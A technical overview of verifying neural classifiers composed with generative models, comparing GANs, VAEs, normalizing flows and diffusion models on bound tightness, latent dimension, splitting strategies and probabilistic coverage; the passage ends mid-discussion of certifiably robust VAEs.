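# Verifying a classifier together with a generative model: GANs, VAEs, normalizing flows and diffusion models compared

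## What it means to verify a classifier together with a generator

Verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves as required on every input in some chosen set. Unlike testing, which checks a finite list of inputs, a proof can cover infinitely many. In the usual definition, given in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), the user supplies a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The verifier either certifies that every input meeting the first condition produces an output meeting the second, or returns a counterexample, which is an input that meets the first condition but whose output fails the second.

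Most work on verifying image classifiers has used one kind of input set, which contains every image obtained by changing each pixel of a correctly labelled photograph x₀ by at most some small ε. These images form a ball around x₀ in pixel space, {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}, and a classifier that keeps the same label across the ball is called locally robust. Local robustness is a sensible property to prove if the concern is adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them.

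A pixel ball is a poor description of most real-world changes to an image. When a person turns their head or a cloud covers the sun, thousands of pixels change together by large amounts. A pixel ball wide enough to contain the turned head also contains meaningless grey images and pictures of other people, so no classifier could give everything in it the same correct label. Defining the right set of images by hand is also infeasible. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted to prove that an aircraft steering by camera stays on its runway, and they note that they would first have had to define all images that look like a runway. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) similarly note that nobody has a formal definition of the property "classifies pedestrians correctly".

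Some image changes, such as rotation and brightness, have a formula. For these, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) puts hand-built layers in front of the classifier to compute the altered image from a few parameters. Snow settling on a street sign has no such formula, so a generative model has to learn the set of altered images from data.

A generative model contains a function G, the generator, that turns a list of numbers z, the latent vector, into an image. Small changes to z tend to change the image in ways that look natural. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) relies on directions in the latent space of already trained models; other researchers had matched some of these directions to head pose and facial expression. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev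 (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent vectors and join them with a straight line; the images along that line show the head turning. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn sets of altered images from data, including changes of lighting. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow (2019) had already proposed using a generative model to define robustness globally, over a very large and representative set of images, instead of the usual small balls around the members of a validation set.

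### The query

Write C for the downstream network, the one whose behaviour somebody wants to prove, and Z for the latent set, the latent vectors for which the property must hold. With S as the set of acceptable outputs, the query is

for all z in Z: C(G(z)) ∈ S.

Feeding the output of the generator G into the classifier C gives one network with z as its input and the pixels as a hidden layer. The verifier only needs the set Z of latent inputs, which can be as simple as an interval for each latent number, so no one has to define "an image of a turned head".

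Authors fill in the pieces differently. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, fix one photograph x with label y and use a generator that takes x as a second input. Their query is

for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ: C(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))) = y,

where μ and σ are networks that compute a centre and a spread in latent space for that photograph. Because σ(x) rescales z, the same δ allows a larger change for some photographs than for others, so two results at equal δ need not be equally strong. Serrano and colleagues have a network that estimates the distance to a lane marker, and they require its error to stay below a tolerance. The true distance is itself an input to their generator, so the property compares an output of the composed network with one of its inputs.

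Composing the generator G with the classifier C means that the verifier's inputs are latent variables instead of pixels. This helps because the latent space often has very few dimensions, and verifiers work much better with five inputs than with thousands. The drawback is that the composed network is deeper, since it contains the layers of both G and C.

A second, more important drawback is that the proof holds only for inputs the generator can produce from Z. If G never produces an image of a wet road, the result doesn't cover wet roads. Serrano and colleagues include this caveat in the name of the property, "global correctness modulo the decoder". G can also produce smeared or impossible images, so the verifier may return a counterexample that no camera would ever record. Wu and colleagues regard this as manageable, since a person can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier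 or the generator is at fault. That is reasonable when verification fails, but a successful proof gives no indication of which images G is missing. Evidence about those has to come from elsewhere, for example from measuring how far each real image lies from the nearest image G can make, as Katz and colleagues do.

### Four kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. To draw a sample, one picks a latent vector z at random from a simple distribution, often uniform or normal, and runs the generator once. All the randomness comes from z, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the image. In a conditional GAN, the generator also takes a label or a physical quantity,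 such as the distance to the car ahead.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder with a decoder. The encoder maps an image to a mean and a spread in latent space, and the decoder maps a latent vector, normally much shorter than the image, back to an image. To generate an image, one samples z from a standard normal distribution and runs the decoder once, so the decoder serves as G. Training adds noise to the encoder's output, and the decoder strictly defines a distribution over images for each z, but people commonly take the mean of that distribution, which makes G deterministic. The encoder helps with verification because it gives the latent position of a particular photograph, and one can then place Z around that position.

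A normalizing flow is an invertible network, so z has exactly as many entries as the image has pixel values. One pass in the generating direction turns a random z into a sample. A pass in the other direction recovers z from an image and gives the image's probability density by the change-of-variables rule p(x) = p(z)·|det ∂z/∂x|. *VeriFlow* (2024) notes that some flow designs make only one of the two directions efficient. Because the density is available, a proof can instead cover all images whose density exceeds a threshold.

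A diffusion model starts from an array of noise, usually the same size as the image, and passes it repeatedly through a network trained to remove noise. One sample takes from a handful of passes to about a thousand. Many samplers also add fresh noise after each step, so their latent vector has to include all the added noise as well as the starting array. Deterministic samplers add none, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Some diffusion models work in a compressed space and finish with one pass through a decoder.

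### How a verifier settles the query

Most verifiers are designed for networks whose only non-linear part is the ReLU, the function max(0, x). Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it equals a linear map plus a constant on each of finitely many regions. If the input to a ReLU is positive for every z in Z, the unit copies its input, and if the input is always negative, the unit outputs zero. The unit is linear over Z in both cases, so it is easy to verify. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input can have either sign over Z.

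A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. There are three common designs. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) treats each unstable ReLU as a logical choice between "copy" and "zero" and looks for a combination of choices that violates the property. Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

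y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

force y to equal max(0, x) exactly. Branch and bound computes a cheap bound first and splits the problem in two only where the bound fails to decide it, then repeats on each half. With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations in the worst case. The general problem is NP-hard, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason why verifiers for large networks usually settle for sound but incomplete answers.

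An incomplete verifier returns either "proved" or "unknown", and a "proved" result is correct. The standard method is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on each layer's outputs in turn and checks the final bounds against the property.

A small example shows how bound propagation can lose the dependence between pixels. Let z range from −1 to 1, and let the generator produce a two-pixel image with x₁ = max(0, z) and x₂ = max(0, −z). Both ReLUs are unstable, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative. At most one pixel is nonzero for any z, so x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, bounds each pixel between 0 and 1 but doesn't track their shared dependence on z, so its upper bound on the sum is 2. Propagating linear bounds in z instead gives x₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and x₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2, which add up to exactly 1.

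A slightly different property is that the two pixels are never both above 0.4. This is also true, but the linear bounds allow both pixels to be 0.5 at z = 0, so the method returns "don't know". If Z is split at zero, one pixel is always dark in each half, which proves the property without further splitting.

Mirman and colleagues describe the same failure with faces. Any method that encloses the generated images in a convex set must also include the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, which shows a head facing both ways, and the classifier may well misclassify it. The problem is worse here than for an ordinary pixel ball, which is already convex, because the images that a generator makes from a simple latent set lie along a strongly curved surface.

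*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results that show how much splitting helps in practice. One benchmark, LinearizeNN, joins the runway-image generator to the aircraft's controller and contains 60 questions. The property holds in 59 of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, proved 14 of the 59. Eight tools that go on to split or compute exactly settled all 60.

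### What counts as tractable

People use "tractable" to mean different things when they describe a verification problem. Four separate measures are useful for comparing generators, and a generator can do well on one and very poorly on another.

Existing verifiers can encode a ReLU generator exactly. But Wu and colleagues observe that most image generators end in a sigmoid or tanh, S-shaped functions that squeeze pixel values into a fixed range, and no finite set of affine pieces can represent these functions exactly. A verifier built for ReLUs then has to enclose the curve between straight lines, so a counterexample it finds may be spurious, meaning that the enclosure allows it but the real network does not. Serrano and colleagues instead use dReal, an SMT solver that handles S-shaped functions directly, up to a chosen numerical precision. However, their method can also return a third answer,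 "unknown", and raising the precision is not guaranteed to resolve it.

The next measure is tightness, the gap between the computed bound and the true extreme value. In the toy case, interval arithmetic gave a bound of 2 when the true value was 1. A loose bound makes a complete verifier split the problem more often and leaves an incomplete verifier unable to reach a conclusion.

The time a proof takes means little without the hardware and the time limit. The contest's cGAN benchmark has 21 questions about conditional GANs with five inputs each, in networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters. The total time limit is six hours, or about 17 minutes per question. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Another tool, NNV, found 11 counterexamples and proved nothing, which suggests that proofs are much harder. SobolBox, which samples and optimises without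 computing guaranteed bounds, answered all 21, but Ladner and colleagues list two of its answers as wrong.

The last measure is latent coverage, the probability that a latent vector drawn as in normal sampling falls inside Z. Katz and colleagues draw two latent numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 and verify the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which gives a coverage of 0.8² = 0.64. This is unusually high. For a latent vector with independent standard normal entries, the box from −1 to 1 in each dimension contains about 47% of the probability in two dimensions, 2% in ten, and roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in a hundred. A line segment, such as the one between two head poses, has zero coverage in any latent space of two or more dimensions, even if every image on it is verified.

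Low coverage is sometimes acceptable. Someone who wants to know whether one particular face keeps its label as it turns doesn't need a proof that covers the rest of the distribution. Low coverage becomes a problem when a reader mistakes a local proof for a statement about the generator's output in general, which is easy to do when the results on the other three measures are good. For instance, the result of 20 out of 21 on the cGAN benchmark is for questions that restrict the distance and the latent variables to small ranges.

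## How depth and latent dimension affect bounds and search

One way to verify C(G(z)) is to first compute the range of values each pixel of G(z) can take over all z in Z, then verify C on every image within those ranges. This works with any existing classifier verifier, but the ranges also include many images that G cannot produce from any z in Z.

The two-pixel generator from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Again let z range from −1 to 1, with G(z) = (max(0, z), max(0, −z)). Now add a classifier whose margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the best wrong label, is

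m = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂.

The classifier is right whenever the margin m is positive. For z above zero, the image is (z, 0) and the margin is 1.5 − z. For z below zero, the image is (0, −z) and the margin is 1.5 + z. The smallest margin is 0.5, at z = 1 and z = −1, so the property holds.

The two-stage method starts with the ranges 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, which are as tight as possible for each pixel on its own. It then takes the worst corner, x₁ = x₂ = 1, and gets a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails. More computing time on C wouldn't help, because the image (1, 1) has a margin of −0.5. Even a complete verifier would return that image as a counterexample if given only C and these ranges.

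The usual remedy for such false alarms is to check the counterexample against the real system and, if it is spurious, refine the model and try again (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*). Here the check means looking for a z with G(z) = (1, 1). For two pixels one can see that none exists, but for a large generator this search is itself a hard problem.

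Linear bound propagation through the composed network avoids the false alarm. In the version that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, use, the method starts at the output and replaces each layer by linear bounds in terms of the layer before it. The margin has a coefficient of −1 on each pixel, so a lower bound on the margin needs upper bounds on the pixels. Substituting the linear bounds from the previous section, (z + 1)/2 and (1 − z)/2, gives

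m ≥ 1.5 − (z + 1)/2 − (1 − z)/2 = 0.5.

The terms in z cancel, which leaves the exact minimum. They cancel only because both bounds are still expressions in z when the method adds them. If the method instead replaces the bounds with the numbers 1 and 1 at the boundary between G and C, the result is −0.5 again.

Splitting Z at zero also gives 0.5, even with plain intervals, at the cost of two bound computations instead of one.

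The same loss occurs wherever intervals connect components. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) studies the taxiing aircraft, where the steering command feeds into equations of motion. The earlier method bounded the command, then combined its largest value with the largest heading error. But the controller steers against the heading error, so the two don't normally peak together. From one small starting cell, the earlier method found 18 cells that the aircraft might reach in one step. Keeping the dependence between state and command reduced this to 13.

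### Depth

Whether the generator's extra layers loosen the bounds depends on the layers and on the method.

If a layer takes two numbers a and b, each between −1 and 1, and outputs a + b and a − b, each output lies between −2 and 2. A second such layer, applied to those outputs, gives 2a and 2b, which also lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats its two inputs as unrelated and returns −4 to 4. Every further pair of layers doubles the factor by which the interval is too wide. Linear bounds are exact here because substituting one linear expression into another introduces no error.

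Linear bounds lose precision only at the non-linear units. For an unstable ReLU, whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the tightest linear upper bound exceeds the function by at most −ul/(u − l), at an input of zero. This gap is 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 1 for inputs between −2 and 2. Because l and u are themselves computed bounds, loose bounds in one layer widen the input ranges in the next, which widens the gaps there, and so on through the network. The weights of later layers can also magnify each gap.

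Slack also makes the verifier treat some stable ReLUs as unstable. If a unit's true input ranges from 0.1 to 1 but the computed range is −0.3 to 1.4, the verifier has to relax or split a unit that is always active. The classifier's layers come last in a composed network, so all the slack built up in the generator loosens their bounds.

Splitting can help only if the initial bounds are not too loose. Shi and colleagues tested this on sigmoid networks with 100 units per layer that classify handwritten digits. On a six-layer network, adding branch and bound raised the number of proofs from 62 to 71 out of 100. On a nine-layer network, the number stayed at 62, although an attack found no counterexamples for 92 of the images. Shi and colleagues attribute this to loose initial bounds, possibly because the networks had not been trained for robustness. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because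 a six-layer tanh network showed no gain either.

Depth also increases the number of cases, but many of the 2ⁿ combinations of n unstable ReLUs can't occur when the latent space has few dimensions. With one latent dimension and a single layer of 100 ReLUs, each unit switches at most once as z moves along its range, so there are at most 101 cases. With five dimensions, the same layer produces at most about 79 million cases, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. With fifty, more than half of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations can occur.

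A second layer cuts each of those regions again, and a third layer cuts the results. Even a single latent variable can produce a huge number of cases. For example, the function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) uses two ReLUs to fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length. Stacking 20 copies takes 40 ReLUs and gives a function with 2²⁰ linear pieces, more than a million.

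### The hardness result and its limits

*Reachability* is the problem of deciding whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. If that set consists of the unacceptable outputs, any such input is a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLU activations and shows that the problem is in NP for every piecewise linear activation.

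Membership in NP means that a counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. Nobody knows of a similarly short certificate that works for every true property.

Verification is hard because ReLUs can encode logic puzzles. Ladner and colleagues include a contest benchmark that turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and solving it means finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. If the variables are exactly 0 or 1, one can write this clause as 1 − max(0, q − p − r), which equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. To enforce that condition, one can add x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, a term that is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that settles every such network quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

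This worst-case result rules out (unless P = NP) an algorithm that is fast on every ReLU network. It doesn't show whether a particular trained generator is hard to verify, since training doesn't normally produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle. The best tool in the 2026 contest settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, but only 38 of a set of 60 questions about image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues chose partly because an earlier run had timed out on them.

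Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, separate the effect of depth from that of input dimension, which is more useful for comparing generators. They consider a ReLU network with ℓ layers, at most n units per layer and d inputs. Their algorithm goes through the layers in order. On each region where the network so far is linear, it finds the smaller regions into which the next layer divides it, and at the end it solves a linear program on every region. The running time is

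n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N),

where poly(N) is some polynomial in the number of bits N that describe the network and the property. For a composed network d is the latent dimension, and the number of pixels appears only in n and N.

The formula gives an exponent of 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 for a four-layer classifier with 32 × 32 grey pixels as inputs. Putting a five-layer generator with five latent numbers in front of the classifier makes the network deeper but lowers the exponent to at most 8 × 5 = 40. Doubling the latent dimension doubles the exponent, and doubling the depth roughly doubles it.

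Froese and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The exponent must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when d is fixed. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. Approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Bound propagation is fast because it doesn't guarantee how close its bound is to the true value.

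In practice, the formula greatly overestimates the difficulty of verification. The network for the taxiing aircraft has eight layers and four inputs, so its exponent is 28, which would make enumeration infeasible at any realistic width. Yet the better contest tools solved all of the LinearizeNN benchmark, which uses a version of this network. Each question covered one part of the state space, where many ReLUs can be stable, and branch and bound never has to list regions that a quickly computed bound has already ruled out.

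### Splitting ReLUs or splitting the latent set

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split on an unstable ReLU or on a latent variable.

A ReLU split keeps all of Z and adds a condition, such as "this unit's input is positive". Each split takes little compute, because tools such as the one Shi and colleagues extend don't recompute the bounds of all other units afterwards. There are finitely many ReLUs, so the search must end. But the number of ReLUs to choose from grows with the size of the network, and a generator of larger images usually has more units near its output.

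A latent split divides the latent box Z, for example at z₃ = 0. If the verifier recomputes all bounds on the smaller box, a single split can tighten every layer and stabilise many ReLUs at once. For curved functions such as tanh, halving the input range reduces the gap between the function and its best straight-line approximation to about a quarter. Dividing each latent variable into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two variables, 10,000 for four and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. A larger image makes each cell slower to bound but doesn't add cells. A verifier that splits only where the bound fails may need far fewer cells, but the number still grows with latent dimension. If the true minimum lies on the boundary of the property, the bounds may keep approaching it without ever reaching it.

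The number of cells quickly limits how finely the latent space can be split. For an emergency braking system, Cai and colleagues divided distance and speed into a 100 × 100 grid but did not split the ranges of the four latent variables. Splitting each of those ranges into ten parts would have increased the number of cells from 10,000 to 100 million.

Latent coverage makes the choice harder. Suppose that z has ten independent standard normal entries and that the bounds are tight enough only on cells up to a certain size. Extending the latent set from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] in every dimension raises the probability that z lies in the set from about 2% to about 63%, but multiplies the number of cells needed by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

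Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which came third in the contest, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks, while CORA, which came sixth, splits both at the same time. A composed network with five latent inputs and millions of weights has few inputs but is a large network, so PyRAT's rule doesn't clearly favor either kind of split, and it may be worth trying both.

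### Layer types

Generators contain layers that are rare in the small classifiers on which people first developed verifiers. Some look complicated but cost nothing in precision. A transposed convolution, which GAN generators and VAE decoders use to enlarge a small array into an image, is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs. Batch normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but after training both are stored constants, so it too is affine:

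y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

This holds only if the generator runs in inference mode. In training mode, μ and σ come from the current batch, so each image depends on the others in it.

| Layer | What it computes at inference | How a verifier can encode it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolution, transposed convolution, average pooling | An affine map | Exactly |
| Batch normalization | An affine map with stored statistics | Exactly, often by merging it into the layer before |
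| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max pooling | A piecewise affine function | Exactly, after enough splits |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GeLU, exponential | A curve | With lines above and below; splits narrow the gap |
| Attention | Products and a softmax, which consists of exponentials and a division | With separate bounds for each operation |
| Layer, instance and group normalization | Division by a standard deviation of the current data | With bounds for squares, a square root and a division |

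Products loosen the bounds because both factors are uncertain. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds at x = y = 0 allow the product to be anything from −1 to 1, although its true value is 0.

Division and other functions that can grow without limit can also make the output bounds infinite. Cai and colleagues tried to add the aircraft's equations of motion to the network as one more layer. The verifier α,β-CROWN supports the tangent function in those equations, but its first estimate of the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded, so the output bound became infinite and verification failed. Normalization by current data has nearly the same problem when the bounds allow a variance close to zero. Programmers add a small constant to the variance to keep the result finite, but with a common value of 10⁻⁵ the verifier may still have to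 allow for multiplication by more than 300.

One option is to replace the awkward layer. The contest's benchmark of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, uses batch normalization in place of the usual layer normalization. This is reasonable for a generator designed to be verified, but it doesn't help with an existing one, because a proof about the modified network doesn't carry over to the original.

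### Branch and bound beyond ReLU

The only sensible place to split a ReLU is at zero, where it has a kink. A sigmoid has no kink, so the verifier has to choose both a unit and a point. GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the split. It does this in advance for many input ranges and stores the results in a table, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer. To choose the unit, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate how much each candidate split would improve the final bound.

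Choosing which unit to split mattered most. On a four-layer network with sine activations, the verifier proved 4 of 100 difficult questions without splitting and 9 with a simpler splitting rule. Choosing units better raised this to 56, and optimising the split points raised it to 60. GenBaB did worse on a wider network, proving only 22 with 500 units per layer instead of 100, though the sets of questions were not identical.

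Splitting also produced a large gain on a small vision transformer, but most of it came from ordinary ReLU splits. The number of proofs rose from 1 to 49, out of 67 questions for which an attack had found no counterexample, and Shi and colleagues still got 47 when they split only ReLUs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that splitting products and exponentials makes large attention layers tractable.

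GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest. Among other tools, PyRAT has bounds for sigmoid and softmax, but its developers describe splitting only on inputs and ReLUs. Bright, a newer tool, accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The contest's two vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

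Curved functions also make mistakes in the verifier harder to notice. A 2022 version of the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on the nine-layer sigmoid network. Shi and colleagues point out that an attack finds counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of the reported proofs must be wrong.

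## How random sampling becomes a set to be verified

The bounds and searches in the previous section start from a latent set Z, but a generator normally receives random numbers. Someone verifying the composed network C(G(z)) can therefore fix those numbers, let them range over a bounded set, or bound the probability that the property holds.

### Three treatments of randomness

Fixing the randomness means replacing the random numbers with constants, either by drawing them once and keeping the result or by setting them to their mean. The generator is then a deterministic function of its remaining inputs. A proof about this function is certain, but it holds only for those constants. It doesn't apply to the output of a generator that draws new numbers for every image, because that generator will almost surely never draw the same ones again. The proof does apply if the deployed generator uses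 the same constants, as when a VAE always outputs the decoder's mean image.

Letting the random numbers range over a set Z gives the query used so far, "for all z in Z". The set has to be bounded because a normal variable can take any value. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, point out that a model with Gaussian latent variables can produce garbage when those variables are extremely large. A proof over the whole latent space would then fail because of images that almost never occur. Inside Z the guarantee has no exceptions, however improbable, and outside Z there is no guarantee at all. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) includes an example with a VAE for handwritten digits. It lets the latent vector vary within a box and computes a range from lᵢ to uᵢ for each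 output pixel. If s is the original image, the squared reconstruction error is at most

Σᵢ max(|uᵢ − sᵢ|, |sᵢ − lᵢ|)²

for every latent vector in the box, likely or not.

The third treatment gives a lower bound p on the probability that the property holds for a random z. A proof that the property holds everywhere in a bounded set Z already provides such a bound. Failures can then occur only outside Z, so p is at least the latent coverage of Z. For example, a proof with coverage 0.64 shows that at least 64% of generated images satisfy the property.

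Dvijotham and colleagues get a probability bound even when the proof fails on part of the box. They write the property so that a violation means f(z) ≥ 0, and compute a linear upper bound f(z) ≤ νᵀz + g that is valid inside the box. Then

P(violation) ≤ P(νᵀz + g ≥ 0) + P(z outside the box).

Since νᵀz is normal with standard deviation ‖ν‖, the first term is the tail of a one-dimensional normal distribution. With ‖ν‖ = 1, g = −3 and a box that misses 1% of draws, the violation probability is at most 0.0013 + 0.01, or about 1.1%. A larger box shrinks the second term but loosens the linear bound, so Dvijotham and colleagues optimise both jointly by gradient descent. They tested the method only on a small decoder with three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs.

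Branch and bound can tighten such estimates from both sides. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes an algorithm that starts with the bounds 0 and 1 and splits the input space into boxes. If the property provably holds on a box, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If the property provably fails there, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. For example, if the proved boxes contain 0.90 of the probability and the refuted boxes 0.03, the true value lies between 0.90 and 0.97. The algorithm can start with an unbounded input space because it works on the most probable boxes first, and the far tails soon contain too little probability to matter. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier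 tool. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also computes bounds from safe and unsafe regions, for Gaussian inputs that may be correlated.

The exact probability is harder to compute than a yes-or-no answer. Boetius and colleagues note that computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula rather than finding one. The distribution can also be much simpler than the generator's own. For example, Mirman and colleagues bound probabilities for random points on a line segment in latent space.

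Plain sampling takes far less computation. If 1,000 independent draws all satisfy the property, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, regardless of the latent dimension or network size. But this bound can be wrong, and the draws may miss a rare failure. Boetius and colleagues call methods of this kind "probably sound". *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), a recent example, uses random forests to find input regions that, with high confidence, contain few violations and cover most of the inputs that satisfy the property.

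### Coverage of a latent box

Suppose that z consists of k independent standard normal numbers and that Z is the box [−a, a]ᵏ. The latent coverage is

erf(a/√2)ᵏ,

where erf is the error function and erf(a/√2) is the probability that a single standard normal number lies between −a and a. For a box with limits lⱼ and uⱼ in dimension j, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, multiply the factors ½(erf(uⱼ/√2) − erf(lⱼ/√2)) over all dimensions. The probabilities of boxes that don't overlap simply add up.

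| Latent dimension k | Coverage of [−2, 2]ᵏ | a needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 3.5 |
| 784 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.0 |

With a = 2, each latent number falls inside its range about 95.4% of the time. With two latent numbers, both fall inside in 91% of draws. With 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, practically every draw has at least one number outside the range.

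To reach 95% coverage at k = 784, each number has to stay in range with probability 0.95^(1/784), or about 0.99993, which requires a ≈ 4. Doubling the width of the box thus raises coverage from 10⁻¹⁶ to 95%, but the verifier must then prove the property on a box that is eight units wide in all 784 dimensions. Random draws have a length of about √784 = 28, and 95% of them are shorter than about 29. The corners of the box lie at distance 112 from the origin, and a point chosen uniformly from its volume typically has a length of about 65. Almost all of the box therefore consists of latent vectors much longer than any the generator is likely to receive in use, and the proof fails if even one of them produces an image that violates the property. Splitting every dimension once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

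This is a serious problem for normalizing flows and for diffusion models that work directly on pixels, because their latent dimension equals the data dimension. Narrowing the box tightens the bounds, but [−1, 1]⁷⁸⁴ has a coverage of only about 10⁻¹³⁰. A GAN or VAE with only a few latent dimensions largely avoids the problem. Some work on flows replaces the box with polyhedral sets of high-density points.

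Giacomarra and colleagues avoid low coverage by changing the sampler. They find latent boxes on which a planned path provably meets its requirements, then draw z only from those boxes, keeping the relative likelihood of the points inside. Every path the new sampler produces therefore meets the requirements. This is useful when the generator is the product, as in path planning. It helps less when the generator stands in for the images a classifier will receive, because the camera's images won't all correspond to points in the verified boxes.

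### Where the randomness enters

A GAN, a flow and a deterministic diffusion sampler each draw random numbers only at the start, so the coverage formula applies directly if those numbers are standard normal.

A VAE has two latent distributions. It generates new images from a fixed prior, while its encoder maps a given image x to a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x). *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the standard Gaussian as the usual prior but notes that some VAEs use a mixture of Gaussians. For a mixture, coverage is the weighted average of the coverage under each component.

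A coverage figure for a VAE means little unless the author says which distribution it refers to. If the encoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of ten dimensions for an image, the box from −0.2 to 0.2 in every dimension contains 63% of the latent vectors sampled for that image, but only about one in a hundred million draws from a standard normal prior.

Sampling from the decoder's output distribution, instead of taking its mean, adds one random number for every pixel value.

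Diffusion samplers that add fresh noise at every step need far more input variables. If each of T steps draws d numbers, the noise adds T·d variables to the d in the starting array. For a 784-pixel image and 1,000 steps, the noise adds 784,000 variables. Limiting every variable to between −4 and 4 covers 95% of draws for the starting array alone, but only a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻²² when the noise is included. Restoring 95% coverage requires a range of ±5.4 for every variable. Even six steps add 4,704 variables and reduce the coverage of the ±4 range to 71%. Giacomarra and colleagues use a six-step model and set the noise after the starting array to zero. They acknowledge that this greatly reduces the variance of the samples, and the proof holds only for the resulting deterministic sampler.

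### When the latent distribution depends on the input

Wu and colleagues also use networks to place the latent set, but only for one fixed photograph. If somebody can alter the photograph, the encoder's mean and spread can change too, so a guarantee has to hold for a family of latent distributions. Two methods handle this case for VAEs.

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, whose work first appeared in 2021, limit how sensitive the networks can be. A function has Lipschitz constant M if M is the smallest number such that the function never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of M. Their training method keeps this constant below a chosen value for each network. Let a be the limit for the decoder and b the limit for the encoder's mean, and let the encoder's spread be a fixed vector σ. Somebody changes the image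 x by h, and the VAE draws z for the original image and z′ for the altered one. The decoder can stretch the distance between z and z′ by at most a, which leads to

P(‖G(z′) − G(z)‖ > r) ≤ a²(b²‖h‖² + 4‖σ‖²)/r².

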